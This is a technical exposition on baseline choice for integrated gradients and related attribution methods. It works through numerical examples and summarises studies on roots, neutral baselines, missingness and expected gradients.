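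*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) shows how transformer layers break Srinivas and Fleuret's formula. If the formula holds for two functions, it gives twice the correct value for their product (as it does for x1·x2) and zero for their quotient. For LayerNorm, a normalization layer similar to RMSNorm, the total approaches zero as the added constant shrinks. Attention and several common activation functions also break the formula.

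Their remedy changes the gradients but not the model's output. When computing gradients, they treat attention weights and the denominators of normalization layers as constants. Where a layer multiplies two branches together, they halve the gradients of both. The input terms and bias terms then add up to the output again. For x1·x2 + 5 at (2, 3), halving gives 3 + 3 + 5 = 11.

Treating x1 as a constant would also correct the total, but it would give 0 to x1 and 6 to x2. Mehri and colleagues prove that any two weights that add up to 1 give the correct total, so the formula doesn't determine the split. Treating attention weights as constants has a similar drawback, since it ignores how an input affects those weights.

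They tested the remedy on image transformers by hiding the highest-ranked parts of each picture first. Methods scored higher when their ranking did more damage to the model's predictions. Averaged over four datasets, the remedy raised the score from 48.1 to 62.8 for a FullGrad variant that also covers the inner layers. Input times gradient rose only from 37.0 to 38.1, so correcting the total made little difference to the attributions of the inputs alone. Integrated gradients scored 36.6 and a random ranking 26.9.

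In recent work on language models, Arora and colleagues treat input times gradient as a single-step approximation of integrated gradients and test the two as separate methods.

### Spreading the offset over the inputs

Economists can't leave a fixed cost unassigned if prices have to cover it. Mirman and colleagues show that the simplest rules for dividing it have odd consequences.

One rule covers a fixed cost by adding the same amount to the price of every unit sold. If a firm sells 5 litres of oil and 5 kilograms of flour, sales of each good cover half of the fixed cost. Measuring the flour in grams turns 5 units into 5,000, and flour sales then cover almost all of it. The prices should not depend on the choice of units.

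Another rule divides the fixed cost equally among the goods. Suppose a firm has a fixed cost of 10 and makes four red cars and one blue car, each of which costs the same to produce. The rule assigns 5 to the red cars, or 1.25 each, and 5 to the blue car. This violates the axiom that goods with the same effect on cost have the same price. Mirman and colleagues state that every rule that ignores variable costs when dividing the fixed cost has one of these two faults.

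Their own rule keeps four of the usual axioms: prices cover the whole cost, they adjust to changes of units, goods with the same effect on cost have the same price, and a cost function that rises faster leads to prices at least as high. They replace the fifth, the axiom about splitting the cost, with two weaker ones:

- When we split the variable cost into parts, each part brings some amount of the fixed cost with it. These amounts add up to the whole fixed cost, and pricing each part together with its amount and adding the results gives the original prices.
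- A part with a larger variable cost brings at least as much of the fixed cost as a part with a smaller one.

The first axiom doesn't say how large each amount is, only that suitable amounts exist. But the two together leave one possibility. The amounts have to add up when parts are combined, and they can't fall as the variable cost rises, so they must be proportional to the variable cost. The only rule that satisfies all six axioms multiplies every Aumann-Shapley price by

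1 + (fixed cost) / (total variable cost)

For the technology that costs x1 + x2 + 9, making six of each good has a variable cost of 12 and a total cost of 21. The proportional rule multiplies each good's variable cost by 21/12, or 1.75, raising each good's charge from 6 to 10.5. The charges based on the cheapest technology at every level of output were 12 and 9. Both methods cover the full 21, but the proportional rule also works for a firm that has no other technology to choose from.

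For a model's prediction, the same rule multiplies every attribution by F(x) / (F(x) − F(x')). For x1·x2 + 5 at (2, 3), it raises the two attributions from 3 each to 5.5 each. For an insurance premium of 500 and a baseline customer who pays the minimum charge of 100, it multiplies every attribution by 1.25.

The economists assumed that costs are never negative and that the variable cost isn't zero. Model outputs need not meet these conditions, and the results can then be absurd:

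| F(x') | F(x) | Attributions | Factor | Scaled attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 3 and 3 | 1.83 | 5.5 and 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 and −0.2 | 6 | 1.8 and −1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 and −0.3 | −4 | −0.8 and 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 and −0.2 | none | none |

In the second row, an input gets an attribution of 1.8, though the probability can't exceed 1. In the third, scaling reverses the signs, so the input that lowered the probability appears to have raised it. Letzgus and colleagues point out that scaling can make any attribution method formally conservative, but the scaled numbers are unlikely to reflect what each input contributed. Scaling makes sense for dividing a bill, where somebody has to pay the fixed part, but it is hard to justify as an explanation of a model.

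Proportional division also charges part of the fixed cost to every good that has a variable cost, even goods unrelated to the fixed cost. *Allocation of fixed costs and the weighted Shapley value* studies a rule that divides an additional fixed cost only among the participants it concerns, in proportion to weights set in advance. A telephone company could use this rule to charge a new line only to the offices that the line serves. To apply the rule to a model's offset, a user would have to decide which inputs the offset concerns and what weight to give each, because a constant added to the output depends on none of the inputs.

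## Choosing among several roots

Using a root as the baseline makes the attributions add up to the output, but a function with one root usually has many, and each can divide the output differently. *FRInGe* (2026) describes the same problem for baselines in general, where different choices can give "qualitatively different explanations" of one prediction. Researchers have proposed using the root nearest to the input, a point where a classifier is undecided, or an average over many realistic inputs.

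### The same total with different splits

The function x1·x2 is zero wherever either input is zero. Here are the attributions at (2, 3) from three of its roots:

| Root | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (0, 3) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 6 | 6 |

On the path from (0, 3), only x1 changes, so it gets the whole output. From (2, 0), only x2 changes.

Other roots give more extreme results. From the root (0, b), x1 rises by 2 while its slope averages (b + 3)/2, so its attribution is 3 + b. The other input changes by 3 − b while its slope averages 1, so its attribution is 3 − b. With b = 5 the attributions are 8 and −2, and with b = 100 they are 103 and −97. Any two numbers that add up to 6 are the attributions from some root, so conservation alone doesn't limit either one.

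Linear functions have the same problem if they have an offset. Letzgus and colleagues point out that a linear function with weights wᵢ and a root x̃ can be rewritten as the sum of wᵢ × (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ). The offset disappears from the formula because the root has absorbed it. For 2x1 + x2 + 3 at (1, 1), the output is 6 and the roots form the line 2x1 + x2 = −3:

| Root | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
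| (−2, 1) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| (−1.4, −0.2) | 4.8 | 1.2 | 6 |
| (−1, −1) | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| (0, −3) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| (1, −5) | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The baseline (0, 0) gives attributions of 2 and 1 and leaves the offset of 3 unattributed. Choosing a root therefore divides the offset between the inputs, although the user may not notice this.

### The nearest root

Montavon and colleagues want a root that removes the detected object from a picture and leaves the surroundings as they were. They turn this into a rule by asking for the root closest to the input x, which is the solution ξ of the problem

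minimise ‖ξ − x‖² subject to F(ξ) = 0, with ξ a permitted input

For 2x1 + x2 + 3 at (1, 1), the shortest path to the line of roots moves against the slopes, (2, 1). Each step of (−2, −1) lowers the output by 5, so it takes 1.2 steps to get from 6 to 0. The nearest root is (−1.4, −0.2), and the attributions are 2 × 2.4 = 4.8 for x1 and 1 × 1.2 = 1.2 for x2. For any linear function, using the nearest root as the baseline divides the output in proportion to the squared slopes, here 4 to 1.

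The split therefore ignores the values of the inputs. At (0, 3) the output is also 6, and x1 again gets 4.8 even though it is zero. In the flat-pricing model, the slopes of 2,000 and 10,000 have squares in the ratio 1 to 25, so the nearest root gives 5,000 of the 130,000 price to the area and 125,000 to the rooms. This root is a flat of 47.5 square metres with −9.5 rooms. The result also depends on the units. If we measure area in hundreds of square metres, the area gets almost 129,700. Restricting the search to permitted inputs solves the problem in this model, because the only root without negative values is a flat with no area and no rooms.

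For x1·x2 at (2, 3), the nearest root is (0, 3), so x1 gets all the credit. At (3, 2), the nearest root is (3, 0), so x2 gets it all. The smaller factor always gets credit for the whole product. At (2.5, 2.5), two roots are equally near, so a tiny change in either input can move all the credit from one input to the other.

Montavon and colleagues have a reason for preferring the nearest root. If F is smooth and positive at the input, the gradient at the nearest root points towards the input, so none of the Taylor attributions is negative. This guarantee does not extend to integrated gradients, which uses the slopes along the whole path. Take

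F(x) = (x1 + x2) × (2 + sin(3x1 − 3x2))

at (1, 1), where the output is 4. The second factor is never below 1, so F is zero only where x1 + x2 = 0, and the nearest such point is (0, 0). Both slopes there are 2, which gives Taylor attributions of 2 and 2. At stage α of the path to (1, 1), the slopes are 2 + 6α and 2 − 6α. They average 5 and −1, so integrated gradients gives 5 and −1. Both pairs add up to the output.

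Finding the nearest root is also hard in a large network. Each input needs its own search, which takes many evaluations of the function and its gradient and may fail because the problem is generally not convex. Montavon and colleagues therefore expand one neuron at a time instead.

### Choosing a root for every neuron

Working neuron by neuron makes roots easy to find but leaves more choices to make, because each ReLU neuron's weighted sum is zero on a whole line or plane of inputs. Each rule for propagating relevance sets a direction and follows it from the neuron's actual inputs until the sum reaches zero. For a neuron that computes ReLU(2x1 + x2 + 3) from the inputs (1, 1), following the direction of the weights leads to the nearest root and assigns relevance of 4.8 to x1 and 1.2 to x2. Another common rule follows the direction of the inputs themselves, leaving out any with negative weights.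 It reaches the root (−1, −1) and assigns 4 to x1 and 2 to x2.

*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) concludes that there is no principled way to choose between such rules. Montavon and colleagues chose them mainly by the type of input, with one rule for inputs that cannot be negative and another for unrestricted ones, but many roots qualify in either case. The method's developers later suggested asking users what kind of explanation they find easiest to understand.

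Sixt and Landgraf also show that the theory has a problem whether or not the roots move with the input. If each layer's root stays fixed when its input changes slightly, the result is essentially the gradient at the input times the distance from the root. The method was supposed to be more stable than the plain gradient, so this defeats much of its purpose. If the roots do move, their rate of movement affects the result, because each layer's expansion differentiates the attributions from the layer above. The theory doesn't restrict that rate, so a suitable choice of roots can justify any explanation.

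A further objection is that a first-order Taylor expansion of a ReLU network is guaranteed to be exact only if the root and the input lie in the same linear region, where one linear formula applies. Sixt and Landgraf tested this on an untrained three-layer network with 1,000 random inputs. Under one of the four rules they tried, only 38.7% of the roots had the same gradient as the input, which they must have to share its region. For 13.85%, the network's output was the same at the supposed root as at the input, so these roots could not explain the output. One random network is enough to refute a general guarantee, but it is little evidence of how often trained networks behave this way.

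Integrated gradients avoids the problem with linear regions because it adds up the slopes in every region that the path crosses. It can still be criticized on the grounds that a free choice of root can justify anything. For example, a user who can pick a new root (0, b) for every input to x1·x2 can produce whatever attributions they like.

### Roots that are adversarial examples

The nearest root of an image classifier may look the same as the original picture. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, each weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and a picture scores 1. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, to zero. Integrated gradients from this root gives every pixel an attribution of 0.0001, whatever the picture shows.

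An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to change a model's output. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a carefully altered image can score zero for a label such as "elephant". If this image serves as the baseline, the attributions may reflect how it was altered. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore ask that the baseline contain no signal, as a black image does, in addition to having a score near zero.

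Another solution is to look for a root that is a plausible input. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) defines an ideal baseline for medical data as one that has a neutral prediction and differs from the patient's data only in the features responsible for the original prediction. Integrated gradients then gives zero to every other feature, because those features do not change along the path. The definition assumes we already know which features are responsible, so in practice the baseline has to be approximated. The paper proves an upper bound on the resulting error that tightens as the approximation approaches the ideal.

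Generative models can supply such approximations. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) describes a method called MedXGAN, which edits a medical image so that the classifier's output is about zero but the image still looks realistic. The method then averages the gradients along a curved path of realistic images between the two and multiplies this average by the difference between them. Even with an exact root, the resulting attributions may not sum to the model's output. For example, suppose the model is x1·x2 and the path is the curve (2t, 3t²) from (0, 0) to (2, 3). The gradient averages 1 in each coordinate, so the attributions are 2 and 3, which sum to 5 instead of 6. Multiplying the gradient by each small step along the curve and then summing would give 6.

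### Baselines on the decision boundary

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) deliberately use adversarial examples as baselines in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*. They argue that an explanation of a classification should identify the features that put the input on one side of the decision boundary, the set of points where the predicted class changes. Their baseline is the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. Finding it exactly is NP-hard for ReLU networks, meaning no known method is fast in every case, so they run several algorithms for generating adversarial examples and keep the closest result.

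A point on the decision boundary need not be a root of the predicted class's logit, which is the output being explained. At that point, the predicted class's logit equals a rival class's, and both might be 8. If the predicted class's logit is 12 at the input, attributions that use the boundary point as the baseline add up to only 4. The boundary point is a root of the difference between the two logits, so attributions for that difference are conservative.

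Wang and colleagues compared their method with ordinary integrated gradients on 1,500 photographs with a box drawn around the object. On a standard network, 54% of the attribution fell inside the box with their method and 50% with a baseline of zeros. On a network trained to resist adversarial examples, the figures were 74% and 65%. The largest gap was in the share of attributions inside the box that were positive, which on the standard network was 87% with their method and 51% with the baseline of zeros. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary baseline may explain part of this gap. By Montavon and colleagues' argument, a nearest boundary point should favour positive attributions, so a high share of them is weak evidence that the method finds the right pixels.

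Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, add the requirement that the boundary point should resemble the training data. Their search for such points works as follows for two classes:

1. Start from a known example and compute the model's prediction.
2. Pick a random example of the class that the model currently considers less likely, and move towards it. The step is larger when the probability is further from 0.5.
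3. Repeat until the probability is 0.5, within a chosen tolerance.

Because the search always moves toward real examples, it tends to cross the boundary in regions covered by the training data. The user then picks the boundary point closest to the input.

In their tests, the closest boundary points gave only positive attributions, while distant ones gave mixed signs. They explain the mixed signs by paths that cross the boundary again on the way to the input. But for the sine function above, the nearest root gives a negative attribution even though the path from it meets no other root, so closeness does not guarantee positive values. All their data were synthetic, from examples with two features to simulated brain images with 5,290 features, so it is unclear how well the search works on real medical data.

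### A neutral value chosen by the user

Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, let the decision-maker define the neutral value. If a bank rejects applicants whose predicted risk of default is above 20%, the neutral value is 20%, because a prediction of 20% favors neither approval nor rejection. The paper is about Shapley values, but integrated gradients needs a baseline for the same purpose.

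Many applicants could have a predicted risk of exactly 20%, so Izzo and colleagues narrow the choice to "fair baselines". In a fair baseline, every feature is at the same percentile p of its distribution, or at 1 − p if raising the feature lowers the output. For a risk score that rises with debt and falls with income, p = 0.3 means the 30th percentile of debt and the 70th percentile of income. Raising p from 0 to 1 takes the output continuously from its lowest value to its highest, so at some p it equals the neutral value. Unlike the nearest root, this baseline does not depend on the units, because converting debt from dollars to cents does not change any applicant's percentile.

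This procedure is simple for a network with a single layer. In a deeper network, a feature can raise the output in some cases and lower it in others. Izzo and colleagues therefore work backwards through the layers and find a separate baseline for each copy of a neuron in the first hidden layer. The user then has several baselines to inspect instead of one, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

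They tested the neutral baseline on 100 synthetic datasets and on records of credit card defaults. As they removed features in order of importance, it was the only baseline for which the model's confidence fell steadily to zero on both kinds of data. Confidence here is the size of the log-odds, which is zero at a probability of 0.5, so a baseline for which the model outputs 0.5 is bound to do well at the end of this test. They also retrained the model without the features that each method ranked highest. On the credit card data, the neutral baseline identified the most useful features. On the synthetic data, averaging over baselines drawn from the dataset did better.

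### Reference values in regression

A model that predicts a price has no decision boundary, so Letzgus and colleagues ask the user for a reference value. Subtracting a reference value of 1,000 gives the function g(x) = F(x) − 1,000, which may have many roots.

Letzgus and colleagues describe an auction with bids of 1,100 and 900, where the price is the higher bid, max(x1, x2). They say that with a reference value of zero, each bidder gets roughly half of the price. This is true of Shapley values. If the higher bid arrives first, it adds 1,100 and the other adds nothing. If it arrives second, it adds 200 to the other bid's 900. The averages are 650 and 450. Integrated gradients gives 1,100 and 0, because the first bid is larger at every point after the start of the path.

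With a reference value of 1,000, the results depend on the root:

| Function | Baseline | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(x1, x2) | (0, 0) | 1,100 and 0 | 650 and 450 |
| max(x1, x2) − 1,000 | (1,000, 1,000) | 100 and 0 | 100 and 0 |
| max(x1, x2) − 1,000 | (0, 1,000) | 183 and −83 | 150 and −50 |
| max(0, max(x1, x2) − 1,000) | (0, 0) | 100 and 0 | 100 and 0 |

The baselines in the second and third rows are both roots of g. In the third row, the second bid begins at 1,000 and falls to 900. It is the higher bid for the first five sixths of the path, so its fall lowers the price by 83 before the first bid overtakes it. The lower bidder then appears to have cost the seller money, but only because the baseline is an auction in which that bidder offered 1,000 and the other offered nothing.

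Letzgus and colleagues suggest averaging the attributions over several roots, which reduces the influence of any one root but takes more computation. They also suggest clipping the function so that it is zero whenever the price is below 1,000, as shown in the last row. The original root (0, 0) is still a root of the clipped function. Along the path from it, the function stays at zero until the higher bid reaches 1,000, ten elevenths of the way. The first bid gets the last eleventh of its 1,100, which is 100.

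Clipping only works if the reference value lies between zero and the prediction. Letzgus and colleagues also warn that it can introduce a bias. Suppose an item's price is the sum of its two parts, x1 + x2 = 900 + 200 = 1,100. From (0, 0), integrated gradients and Shapley values both attribute 900 to the first part and 200 to the second. Clipping at 1,000 makes the parts interact, although they did not in the original price. Integrated gradients then gives 82 and 18, while Shapley values give 50 and 50, because neither part is worth 1,000 alone and whichever is added second gets the full 100.

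Letzgus and colleagues argue against training a classifier to predict whether the price exceeds 1,000 and explaining its output instead, because many functions have the same boundary. If P is the price, P²/1,000 also crosses 1,000 exactly when P does. At a price of 1,100 it equals 1,210, so its attributions would add up to 210 instead of 100. The boundary determines which baselines are available, but the total of the attributions depends on the function's values away from the boundary.

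### Averaging over neutral inputs

Hentschel uses the neutral prediction, f₀, as the reference value. For regression, this is the average outcome. The inputs for which the model predicts f₀ form a level set. They are the roots of F(x) − f₀, so this method is a special case of the averaging that Letzgus and colleagues suggest.

Few real inputs have a prediction of exactly f₀, so the method uses those that come close:

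1. Give each training example a weight that is larger the closer its prediction is to f₀.
2. Adjust the weights as little as possible so that the weighted average prediction is exactly f₀.
3. Compute integrated gradients from each example and take the weighted average of the attributions.

The attributions then add up to F(x) − f₀. Using observed examples keeps the baselines realistic. The adjustment is possible only if some examples have predictions above f₀ and others below it, or some match it exactly. If neither condition holds, Hentschel treats this as a sign that the model is badly calibrated or that the data have changed.

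One should average the attributions rather than the inputs, because the average of neutral inputs need not be neutral. For x1·x2, the points (0, 3) and (2, 0) are both roots, but the function is 1.5 at their average, (1, 1.5). For the input (2, 3), averaging the attributions from the two roots gives 3 and 3, which add up to 6. Integrated gradients from the average point gives 2.25 and 2.25, which add up to 4.5.

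Users who need a single baseline to show an auditor can take the neutral point closest to the average input. Hentschel accepts that this point may not resemble any real case.

### Three experiments with neutral baselines

Hentschel compared the method with a baseline at the average input and with expected gradients, which averages over all the training data. The first experiment used the function (x1 − 1)² + x2, with both inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. The average output is 2, but the output at the average input, (0, 0), is only 1. Averaged over a million inputs, the attributions were:

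| Method | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline at the average input | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Expected gradients | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hentschel's method | 0.44 | −0.44 | 0.00 |

The attributions in the first row sum to the wrong total for explaining a difference from the average output, because their baseline is not neutral. The other two methods have the same total but divide it differently. Hentschel's results also varied less across baselines, with about a quarter of the variance of expected gradients.

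The second experiment used a classifier of small handwritten digits that was 98.1% accurate. For each method, Hentschel averaged the size of every pixel's attribution over 540 test images. His method's averages had a correlation of 0.989 with those from expected gradients and 0.754 with those from a black baseline. His method and expected gradients agreed less on individual images, ranking the same pixel as most important in only about 55% of them.

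In the third experiment, a network predicted the logarithm of house prices in Ames, Iowa, from 80 features. The neutral prediction was 12.014, or about $165,000, while the prediction for the average input was 11.948, or about $154,500. Hentschel's method and expected gradients gave each feature almost the same average importance (correlation 0.996), but the most important feature differed between his method and the alternatives for 17% to 20% of houses. Explaining 1,000 predictions took 1.5 seconds with his method and 18.7 seconds with expected gradients, because he kept only the most heavily weighted baselines.

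### Whether the neutral choice is canonical

Hentschel calls the method canonical because he thinks the basic thing to explain is how a prediction differs from a neutral one. He says that every other baseline brings in additional information, but the experiments support a weaker claim.

Requiring a neutral total does not single out Hentschel's method, since expected gradients also meets that requirement exactly in the first experiment. The two methods differ because he also wants each individual baseline to be neutral. In that experiment, the output at the average input (0, 0) is 1 below the neutral value. Expected gradients gives −1 to x1 and 0 to x2, while Hentschel's method gives −0.56 and −0.44. His method gives x2 a substantial negative attribution even though it has exactly its average value, because inputs with a neutral prediction tend to have a higher x2 than the population as a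 whole. These attributions are correct for a comparison with neutral cases, but they would mislead a user who wants to compare the input with typical cases.

The digits raise a different difficulty, because real images are rarely neutral for an accurate classifier. A neutral image would get a probability of about 10% for each digit, but this classifier's log loss on the test images was 0.062, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 94% for the correct digit. Most of the 23 images that Hentschel kept as baselines are therefore probably not neutral individually, and only their weighted average is. In this case the method is close to expected gradients but uses fewer images.

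The neutral prediction also depends on how we express the output. In the housing experiment, it is the average of the logarithms of the prices, which corresponds to about $165,000. The average price in dollars is higher, because a few expensive houses raise it more than they raise the average logarithm. A model of prices in dollars would have a different neutral prediction and different neutral houses, even if it gave each house the same price as the original model. The neutral prediction depends on the training data too, since a house that is above average in one city could be below average in another.

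Hentschel accepts that other questions need other baselines. He suggests comparing a rejected loan application with accepted ones to explain the rejection, and comparing a girl with other girls to explain her predicted adult height. Using Izzo and colleagues' neutral value instead of Hentschel's reference value can reverse the sign of the attributions' total. If the average predicted risk of default is 5% and the bank's limit is 20%, an applicant with a predicted risk of 10% is riskier than average but safe enough for a loan. The attributions for that applicant's risk have a positive total if the reference value is Hentschel's average, but a negative total if it is the bank's limit.

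## Baselines chosen to stand for missing information

Many users want a baseline that carries no information, such as a black image, so that the attributions show what the actual input adds. This property is called missingness. It neither implies nor follows from being a root, which requires the model's output at the baseline, F(x'), to be zero.

### Empty inputs and roots

In a cooperative game, a player is either in a coalition or out of it, so "missing" has an exact meaning. Most machine-learning models need a value for every input, so someone has to choose a value to represent missing information. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. Using zero to represent a missing blood sugar measurement would give the model a fatal value. If the model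 assigns a risk of 0.95 to that baseline and 0.30 to a patient, the patient's attributions add up to 0.30 − 0.95 = −0.65.

The opposite case comes from climate research. In *Carefully choose the baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) trained a network on maps of yearly temperatures from 80 runs of a climate model, each map with 10,512 grid cells. Given one map, the network predicts the global temperature averaged over all the runs. Averaging removes most of the chance variation in any single run. For a map with 0°C everywhere, the network outputs almost 0°C, so this baseline is nearly a root. The attributions for a simulated map of 2022 then add up to the full prediction of 15.4°C.

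But a planet at freezing point from pole to pole is a specific climate, and the training data contained nothing like it. The map is also a root only in Celsius. In kelvin, the output is about 273 for the baseline and 288.55 for 2022, but the attributions still add up to 15.4.

### Why inputs at their baseline value get nothing

Integrated gradients multiplies each input's average slope by xᵢ − x'ᵢ, so an input equal to its baseline value always gets zero attribution. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets zero. When Sturmfels and colleagues used one to explain why a network had recognised a killer whale, the black parts of the animal got no attribution. A baseline of any other single colour does the same to pixels of that colour.

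A small function shows how far this can distort an explanation. Let x1 be the brightness of a bird and x2 the brightness of the sky behind it, both between 0 and 1. The detector

F(x) = (1 − x1)·x2

gives a high score to a dark bird against a bright sky. A blackbird at (0, 1) scores 1.

| Baseline | F at the baseline | Bird | Sky | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
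| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Farthest from the input (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The model's output is zero for both the black and the white baseline, so the attributions sum to the output for the blackbird image in both cases. But all of the attribution goes to the sky when the baseline is black, and to the bird when it is white.

Sturmfels and colleagues note that black pixels get zero attribution because the baseline uses black to mean "missing", and a missing pixel contains nothing to explain. But black is also the colour of blackbirds, and the model receives the same number in either case.

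### Single baselines in common use

Using a zero baseline assumes that zero means absence, which is reasonable for a word count but doubtful for blood sugar. The meaning of zero also depends on how the user prepared the data. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) points out that standardisation subtracts each input's average, so zero then represents that input's average. Two papers that report a "zero baseline" may therefore be making different comparisons.

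Using a mean baseline assumes that a typical value carries no information, and the attributions sum to F(x) minus the output for the average input. Suppose the average flat in the flat-pricing model has 60 square metres and two rooms, and costs 140,000. For the flat of 50 square metres with three rooms, which costs 130,000, the area gets −20,000 and the rooms get 10,000. These attributions explain why the flat is 10,000 cheaper than average, but they are not shares of its price.

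The average can also be a case that never occurs. Higgs and colleagues trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations whose solutions circle around two lobes. The mean state lies between the lobes, and with that baseline the inputs had similar importance on both. When the researchers kept the same network but moved the baseline to an extreme state at the edge of the left lobe, importance fell almost to zero for nearby states and grew towards the right lobe.

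For images, the mean baseline is often a uniform picture in the average colour, so pixels of that colour get no credit. One way to avoid this is to set every pixel to whichever end of its range is farther from its original value. The last row of the blackbird table uses this baseline, and both parts get credit. Sturmfels and colleagues object that such a picture hardly represents missing information, because it contains a lot of information about the original, rather like a photographic negative.

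Using a blurred copy of the image as the baseline assumes that the information lies in the detail. The attributions then account for only the part of the score that blurring removes. If a classifier gives a photograph 0.9 and its blurred copy 0.4, the attributions add up to 0.5. Blurring barely changes pixels that resemble their neighbours, so a smooth area gets little attribution even if the model relies on it.

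Using random noise as the baseline assumes that a meaningless picture is an empty one. Some pixels will match the noise by chance and get almost no attribution, which leaves speckles in the heatmap. The sum of the attributions also changes from one draw to the next, because it depends on the model's output for the noise.

### Real cases as baselines

A baseline taken from real data is a plausible input, but it contains information of its own, so it doesn't represent missing information. The attributions instead compare the input with that particular example.

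*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (Vu, Vo and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for microscope slides of tissue. Its models cut each slide into patches, turn every patch into a list of numbers, and classify the slide as a whole. A baseline of zeros may carry an unintended meaning in such a model, and an average patch leans towards the more common class. A random patch may come from the same class as the slide, which leaves little difference to explain. To explain why a slide was classified as a tumour, the paper therefore takes the baseline from slides without tumours.

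If the output is the probability of a tumour and the classifier is accurate, an opposite-class baseline scores close to zero, so the attributions are nearly conservative. If the output is a logit, they may not be. For a tumour slide with a logit of 4 and a baseline with a logit of −5, the attributions sum to 9, more than twice the output. The laboratory may also have stained the two slides differently. If the model responds to the stain, the stain gets an attribution, which a pathologist could mistake for evidence of disease.

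In *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) use a heart recording made at rest as the baseline. They object to a zero baseline because no state of the body produces a recording that is zero throughout, and because cardiologists already look for departures from a resting heartbeat. Their network identifies which of seven activities a person is doing, from sitting to running, and was 98.5% accurate on data from 54 people.

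The heartbeats in the resting recording first have to line up with those in the recording to be explained. Otherwise, the difference between the two recordings mostly reflects timing. Getnet and colleagues slide the resting recording through one heartbeat, multiply the two recordings sample by sample at each position, and keep the position where the products have the largest sum.

For an activity such as running, the model's predicted probability at a sitting baseline should be near zero, so the attributions add up to almost the whole output. For "sitting", the probability at the same baseline should be near 1, so the total is close to zero.

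The largest attributions fell around the P and T waves, the low bumps before and after each heartbeat's tall spike. The spike itself got little attribution. Getnet and colleagues say this is because exercise changes the spike least. The alignment may also contribute, since the sum of products tends to be largest when the spikes coincide, and the input then differs little from the baseline there. The researchers did not score their baseline against a zero baseline, so the evidence for it is that the results look medically plausible.

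Several real cases can serve as baselines for one prediction. Mamalakis and colleagues explained the same simulated map of 2022 four times:

| Baseline map | Output at the baseline | Total | Where the attributions were largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | about 0°C | 15.4°C | Between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
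| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

The Himalayas receive large attributions when the baseline is the 1850–1880 climate and small ones when it is a frozen planet. A second attribution method, based on Shapley values, gave almost the same map as integrated gradients for each baseline, so the differences come from the baselines.

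An input can differ greatly from the baseline and still get little attribution. The simulated 2025 had a strong El Niño, a temporary warming of the tropical Pacific, but that region got almost no attribution. The network had apparently learned that El Niño is a poor indicator of the long-term global temperature, so its slopes there were small.

Mamalakis and colleagues think a classifier needs only one baseline, an uninformative input that favours no class, because the comparison is already between the classes. The blackbird detector is a counterexample. If we read its score as the logit for "blackbird" against "no blackbird", the black and white baselines both give a probability of 0.5, yet they produce attributions on opposite parts of the picture. Higgs and colleagues give safer advice, which is to choose a realistic baseline that fits the user's question and report it with every attribution.

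### Averaging over many baselines

Users who don't want to rely on one baseline can average the attributions over many. Expected gradients, a method proposed by Erion and colleagues, draws each baseline x' from a chosen distribution, usually the training data, and draws a stage α of the path at random between 0 and 1. The attribution of input i is the average, over all these draws, of

(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∂F(x' + α(x − x'))/∂xᵢ

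For any one baseline, averaging over α gives the ordinary integrated gradients attribution, and these add up to F(x) − F(x'). Averaging over the baselines then changes only the second term, since F(x) is the same for all of them:

Σᵢ Rᵢ = F(x) − (average of F(x') over the baselines)

For x1·x2 at (2, 3), the baseline (0, 0) gives attributions of 3 and 3, and the baseline (1, 1) gives 2 and 3. The averages are 2.5 and 3, which add up to 5.5. This equals the output at (2, 3), which is 6, minus the average output at the two baselines, which is 0.5.

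The average output replaces the residual, and it can't be zero if the output is a sigmoid or softmax probability. For a well-calibrated classifier, it roughly equals the class's frequency in the training data, so the gap between the sum of the attributions and the model's output is small for a rare class and large for a common one.

Sampling baselines from the data treats a missing value as unknown, so it could be any value that occurs in practice. A black pixel can then get credit, because most of the sampled pictures have some other colour in that place. But in a linear model, expected gradients gives the same attributions as a mean baseline, so an input at its average value still gets zero.

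Inputs that never vary across the training data also get zero attribution. Suppose half the training pictures show blackbirds and half show white birds, always against a bright sky. For the blackbird at (0, 1), the bird gets 0.5 and the sky gets 0. These attributions are right for a comparison with the other training pictures, but the detector still depends on the sky, since it would give the same blackbird a score of zero against a dark one.

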